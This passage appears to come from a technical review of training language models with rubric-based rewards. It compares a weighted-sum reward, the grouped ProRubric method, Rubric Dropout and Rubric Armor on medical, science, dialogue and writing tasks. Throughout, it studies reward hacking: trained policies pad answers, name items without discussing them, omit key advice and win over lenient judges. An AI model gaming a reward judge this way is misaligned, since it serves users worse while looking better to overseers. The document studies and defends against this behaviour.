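| Sum, with KL penalty $\beta = 0.01$ | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, with KL penalty $\beta = 0.04$ | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness. The stronger KL penalty reversed most of that drop, but mainly by keeping the policy close to the untrained model.

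Changing the evaluation judge affected the size of the fall but not its direction. With GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, appropriateness scores fell from 33.7 to 14.4. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, they fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. Two judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided. The main evaluation judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 versus 0.65).

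### Grouping criteria that belong together

Suppose a medical answer has three phases: ruling out emergencies, planning tests and telling the user where to go for care. Each phase has one hard criterion, such as making the right decision, and one easy criterion, such as mentioning a relevant term. All six criteria have equal weight. Response A meets the three easy criteria. Response B meets both criteria for one phase and none of the others.

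| Response | Criteria met | Weighted sum | Grouped by phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three easy ones | 3/6 | 0 |
| B | Both in one phase | 2/6 | 2/6 |

The sum favours A, although A gets every important decision wrong. Grouping pays for a phase only if the response meets all its criteria. If group $k$ has total weight $W_k$ and $q_i$ is 1 when the response complies with criterion $i$, the reward becomes

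$$R_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Grouping also changes which improvements raise the expected reward most. Suppose a policy meets the hard criterion in a phase 10% of the time and the easy one 90% of the time, independently. Under the sum, raising either chance by 10 percentage points adds 0.017 to the expected reward. With grouping, the same increase adds 0.030 for the hard criterion but only 0.003 for the easy one.

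The method, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. It rewrites each group as a paragraph and adds a failure clause, which names something that fails the whole group. The car accident rubric becomes four groups with weights of 59, 118, 36 and 20. The group for recognizing an emergency fails if the response presents the situation as non-urgent. In practice, the judge gives one verdict per paragraph, rather than separate verdicts that a program multiplies together. A developer therefore has fewer verdicts to read, but can't tell from a failed group which criterion the response missed.

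| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original wording, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original wording, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric recovered slightly more but remained 17 points below the untrained model. Group scores are still summed, so the policy can still raise its reward by adding material, and its answers ran to about 9,800 characters. Judges without a rubric disagreed on whether it beat the untrained model.

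The strict all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential, because a single overall score worked equally well. The overall score is harder to interpret, though, since the developer can read every criterion but can't see how the judge weighed them. The same problem arises when principles in a written constitution conflict.

Ordinary fine-tuning did better than any of these rewards in medicine. A policy trained to imitate RubricHub's example answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench. Each example had the highest rubric score among six candidates, so selecting answers with a rubric isn't always harmful. But the gain may come from the quality of the models that wrote the examples, and imitation lowered accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, by 5.7 points.

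### Missing criteria or a bad sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues against the explanation by Mahmoud and colleagues, but its appendix supports both explanations. The paper adds one criterion to every rubric, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The table gives the resulting appropriateness.

| Reward | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
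|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion to the sum gained 8.2 points, and switching to ProRubric gained 10.8. Doing both gained 17.1, close to the 19.0 expected if the two gains were independent, so both explanations seem partly right. However, the added criterion has an unfair advantage because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. ProRubric's failure clauses also introduce new requirements. The version with the original wording tests only how the criteria are combined, and it gained 8.9 points.

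Even with both repairs, the policy scored 11 points below the untrained model. Lenient judging may account for some of this. Before training, Doubao-lite accepted an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected in 27.5% of verdicts on the physicians' criteria. After training with the sum, this rose to 44–46%. The policy had apparently moved towards answers that satisfy a lenient judge, as in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

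Developers can look for these incentives before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured the average change in reward, on a scale of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

When the reward was a sum, an answer could leave out its most important advice, name one more item and score higher. ProRubric removes that gain, but its penalty for the missing advice is still very small.

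### Changing the rubric to make it harder to exploit

A fixed rubric also gives the policy time to learn to exploit a shortcut. If every rubric rewards good organization, for example, the policy can start opening each answer with a bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

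The method makes an advantage that depends on one criterion unreliable, without changing which responses do better on average. Suppose one response beats its group's average by 1 point because of a single criterion, and another does so because of ten criteria worth 0.1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both responses lead by 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation of that lead is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The researchers offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

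GPT-4o-mini judged an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the trusted judge. On difficult HealthBench prompts, the trusted score peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell while the training judge's score kept rising. Over steps 400 to 600, the trusted score averaged 28.2 with all the criteria and 30.1 with half of them dropped. On science questions, the averages were 50.4 without dropout and 57.4 with it.

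Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Peak scores were almost the same with and without it, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from dropout. Each setting had only one run. Removing similar criteria together worked better than removing them separately, since a near-copy can otherwise keep rewarding the same shortcut. With a 50% chance of removal, two copies are both removed 25% of the time if chosen separately and 50% of the time if chosen together. Giving more weight to criteria that separate the policy's responses did worse than no change, with an average score of 27.0 in medicine.

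In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find missing criteria before training starts. One language model writes a response that passes every criterion but has a serious defect, and a second model confirms the defect. A third revises the rubric until the response fails. In one example, the original rubric checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the continent.

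Repeating this process for up to seven rounds raised the rubrics' average accuracy on nine sets of preference pairs from 70.1% to 77.1%, while the number of criteria hardly changed. When the attacker described possible defects without writing a response, accuracy reached only 71.7%. The researchers did not test the method on medical training, where the number of possible defects may be much larger.

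### Where rubric training helped

Their tests on general chat were more encouraging. They trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests and compared them on AlpacaEval 2.0, correcting for length. The table gives the win rates.

| Policy | Before training | Rubrics written directly | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |
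| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

Even the unrepaired rubrics improved all three policies, though the strongest policy gained little from the repair. The length correction removes much of the benefit of longer answers, so padding probably doesn't explain the gains. But GPT-4.1 judged the comparisons, and the researchers did not measure how often the training judge wrongly gave credit.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also covers other domains. For this comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored appropriateness on four general criteria, including one against redundant material. The changes are relative to the untrained model.

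| Domain | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In writing, even the plain sum made answers more appropriate, and two judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy in almost every pair they decided. Both also preferred it in dialogue, despite its lower appropriateness score. In science they disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs it decided. The trained answers were more complete but also more padded, so which answer a reader prefers depends on how much they value completeness.

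Part of the difference between domains may arise because some rubrics give credit for naming an item without discussing it. Under the weighted sum, doing so earned 32% as much as adding real content in medicine and 13% as much in dialogue, but nothing measurable in writing or science. This fits the large fall in medicine, but it doesn't explain why writing improved and science did not. The science rubrics were also much shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria per question against 27 to 32 elsewhere, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of rubric design.
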